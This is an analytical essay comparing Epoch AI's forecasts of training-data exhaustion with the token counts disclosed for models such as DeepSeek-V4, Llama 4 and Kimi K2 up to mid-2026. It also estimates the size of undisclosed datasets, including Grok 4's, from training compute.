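The earlier estimate in nostalgebraist's 2022 essay failed sooner. The essay implied that developers had enough good text for a compute-optimal run of only about 2.2 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that Google trained PaLM 2, released in 2023, on roughly 4 trillion.

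Epoch AI's other 2022 forecasts predicted that general text would run out in 2032 or 2040, so they can't be judged yet. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training tokens are equal to about 3% of the raw stock of text estimated in the 2022 paper.

### The 2024 forecast so far

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is 57% of the 58 trillion that the central trend implies for mid-2026 and just below the bottom of the range. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens were well above the 24 trillion that the trend implied for 2025. If that was still the largest disclosed total in mid-2026, the largest total doubled each year on average after 2024. That growth is slower than the central estimate but within the range, provided that Meta's image tokens count as text.

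The higher growth rates that Epoch AI's researchers gave elsewhere fit the disclosures less well. The table applies each rate to the same starting point of 10 trillion tokens in June 2024.

| Growth rate | Where it comes from | Tokens implied for mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | Square-root rule, if compute grows fourfold | 40 trillion |
| 2.4 times a year | The 2024 paper | 58 trillion |
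| 2.7 times a year | Epoch AI's 2025 report on AI in 2030 | 73 trillion |
| 3 times a year | Jaime Sevilla, April 2024 | 90 trillion |
| 3.2 times a year | Pablo Villalobos, December 2024 | 100 trillion |

Comparing one company's corpora over time avoids some of the problems of comparing corpora from different developers. DeepSeek's disclosed training corpora grew from 14.8 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 33 trillion in mid-2026, a factor of about 1.7 a year. On the 2024 paper's trend, they would have grown to 55 trillion. However, the forecast is about the largest training runs by any developer, and DeepSeek is only one developer.

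No disclosed training run has come close to the effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens given in Villalobos and colleagues' summary. Llama 4 Scout's total is 13% of that stock and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is 11%. However, DeepSeek's corpus is about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens in Epoch AI's filtered stock. The limit for English alone would be lower, at about 45 trillion usable tokens from the web, if English makes up 45% of the filtered text, as it does of Common Crawl's pages.

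The forecast's 80% interval was 2026 to 2032, which leaves about a 10% chance of a date before 2026. That no training run had used the full stock by the end of 2026 is therefore close to what Epoch AI expected, and is hardly evidence for or against the forecast. The slow growth in disclosed token counts is more informative. If datasets grow from the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 2.4 times a year, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in spring 2029. At DeepSeek's own rate of 1.7 times a year, they would reach that size in early 2031. Both dates are later than the forecast's median but within its 80% interval.

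Epoch AI had also calculated that the stock could run out in 2025 if developers overtrained their largest models by a factor of 100. Developers did overtrain models this much, but in smaller training runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on almost 2,500 tokens per active parameter, more than 120 times the Chinchilla ratio. It used only 32 trillion tokens because its pretraining took only about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The most aggressive policy in the 2024 paper called for overtraining by a factor of 100 at 20 times as much compute.

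### Claims that the text had already run out

Elon Musk's claim that AI training had used up human knowledge in 2024 is wrong as stated, because developers still had human text to add. Solar Open's developers extracted 0.4 trillion tokens from PDF files with software they wrote for the purpose, and DeepSeek's researchers found more material in academic documents and other languages. The PDF text is only 2% of Solar Open's corpus, though, and DeepSeek doesn't say how many tokens its new sources supplied.

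Ilya Sutskever's claim about "peak data" is harder to reject. If he meant that the supply of human text had nearly stopped growing while compute kept rising, the increasing use of synthetic text fits his view. But he also predicted that pretraining in its current form would end. That hadn't happened by mid-2026, since DeepSeek used about three times as much pretraining compute for V4-Pro as for V3. He gave no deadline, so he could still prove right.

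Sam Altman expected internet text to run out but didn't say when, so token counts cannot disprove his forecast. He also thought models could generate good text to replace it. Developers have adopted that idea on a large scale. Generated text reached 64% of Solar Open's training mixture in the later phases. Solar Open's developers say good Korean text is scarce compared with English, which is evidence of a shortage in Korean but not of a worldwide one.

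Dario Amodei's 10% chance of stagnation can't be scored either, but his July 2025 estimate of a 20% or 25% chance that models would stop improving covers the period until July 2027. DeepSeek's base models (models before the later stages of training) kept improving in the first year. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, V4-Pro scored 73.5%, up from 65.5% for the previous generation. This doesn't show whether Amodei's estimate was right, because it is only one company's progress and he thought continued improvement was more likely anyway.

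### Estimating hidden datasets from compute

The largest closed models may have much larger datasets than any in the table. The main evidence about the size of these datasets is the models' estimated compute. Villalobos and colleagues applied the square-root rule to compute estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra and got about 13 trillion tokens for each. They took this as a sign that the two undisclosed datasets were of the same order of magnitude as the largest disclosed ones.

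The method can be tested on open models because their developers disclose both the parameter count and the token count. Below, the square-root rule uses each model's compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Pretraining compute | Tokens from the square-root rule | Disclosed tokens | Disclosed count relative to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.4 times |
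| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 4.5 times |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.2 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 4.9 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.7 trillion | 33 trillion | 5.8 times |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 trillion | 22 trillion | 5.9 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 32 trillion | 11 times |

(The figure for K2-Horizon assumes one pass over its corpus.)

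The rule underestimates the amount of training text in every case, usually by a factor of about five. Sparsity explains part of the error, but K2-Horizon 32B is dense and has one of the larger errors. Its developers trained it on nearly 700 tokens per parameter.

The rule comes closest for Llama 3.1 405B, which used by far the most compute. That may be because the largest models tend to be less overtrained, although one model is weak evidence. To estimate the size of a frontier model's undisclosed dataset, an analyst has to decide whether the model resembles Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

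For Grok 4, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

| Assumption about Grok 4 | Tokens implied |
|---|---|
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter, half the compute spent on reinforcement learning | 29 trillion |
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter, all compute spent on pretraining | 41 trillion |
| 39 tokens per parameter, as in Llama 3.1 405B | 57 trillion |
| 240 tokens per active parameter, Nesov's estimate for very sparse models | 141 trillion |
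| 673 tokens per active parameter, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 237 trillion |

The trend implied 24 trillion tokens for the middle of 2025, when Grok 4 came out. The lowest estimate for Grok 4 is slightly above that figure, and the highest is almost ten times as large. If the highest is right, Grok 4 used more than half of Epoch AI's effective stock.

Errors in the compute estimate matter less than uncertainty about the ratio of tokens to parameters. The estimated token count scales with the square root of both, so overestimating compute by a factor of three inflates the count by a factor of only 1.7. The plausible ratios here differ by a factor of more than 30.

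Even a perfect estimate from training compute would count repeated tokens. If Grok 4 trained on a total of 237 trillion tokens in four passes over its dataset, the dataset would have about 59 trillion distinct tokens. The estimate also doesn't measure what share of the tokens people wrote. Compute can therefore suggest that a closed model needed far more tokens than the open ones, but it can't establish that the model exhausted human text.

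The same uncertainty affects the forecast's starting point. If GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had exceeded the square-root rule by as much as DeepSeek-V3 did, each would have trained on about 58 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion. Starting the trend at 58 trillion would move the projected exhaustion date to 2026. The disclosed counts give no sign that developers had datasets of that size in 2024, and DBRX and Llama 3 support the lower figure. Still, the size of the undisclosed datasets remains the largest gap in this test.

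### Why disclosed corpora have grown more slowly

If datasets are growing more slowly than the 2024 trend, a shortage of text may be the reason. Developers may instead be using compute for something other than pretraining, or getting more from each token. A shortage would mean the limit has arrived early, while either of the other changes would delay it.

DeepSeek provides the best evidence that corpora fell behind the forecast because compute grew more slowly. Its pretraining compute grew by a factor of 2.9 between V3 and V4-Pro, or roughly doubled each year. Under the square-root rule, that growth calls for 1.7 times as much text. DeepSeek used 2.2 times as much, which was still less than forecast. If its compute had grown fivefold a year, the rule would have called for 3.3 times as much.

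Some of the compute that could have gone into pretraining may have gone into reinforcement learning. The trade-press report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) describes a recent example from the French company Mistral, whose Large 4 model improved on a preview version after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Mistral credits this extra training with better coding, cybersecurity and reasoning. However, the example doesn't show how Mistral would otherwise have used those weeks.

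A developer can also improve a model by enlarging it while keeping the amount of training text almost the same. DeepSeek's two V4 models are useful to compare because their token counts differ by only 3%. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, while V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. The table compares their base models.

| Test | What it measures | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
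|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 55.2% |
| FACTS Parametric | Facts a model recalls without looking them up | 33.9% | 62.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult multiple-choice questions | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning tasks | 86.9% | 87.5% |

The larger model recalled nearly twice as many facts but was barely better on BIG-Bench Hard, where both scores were already high. This result supports the scaling-law prediction that more parameters can still help after text stops growing. The result is weaker evidence about a true shortage, because V4-Flash was so heavily overtrained that a larger model had a lot of room to improve.

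Evidence for better use of each token is mostly indirect. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's researchers used generated text to get more out of their best data, and they credit the training algorithm Muon with learning more per token. Announcing a later model, K3, Kimi (2026) claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, but that figure concerns compute, so we can't tell from it how much text Moonshot saved. DeepSeek also adopted Muon for V4 but still increased its token count, so any savings didn't replace the demand for more data.

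The case for scarcity is strongest for Korean and weakest for the web as a whole. DeepSeek's researchers removed automatically generated and templated pages, partly to avoid model collapse, and made only about one pass over the corpus. This suggests they still had enough text to be selective, since a developer short of text would likely accept worse pages or repeat good ones more often.

A shortage of text should also show up in developers' budgets. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on obtaining data, and they expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Data budgets would be a useful check on closed developers, whose token counts can't be compared with the trend. A laboratory that still spends most of its money on chips could have used a great deal of human text, but it probably doesn't regard more text as its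 most pressing purchase.
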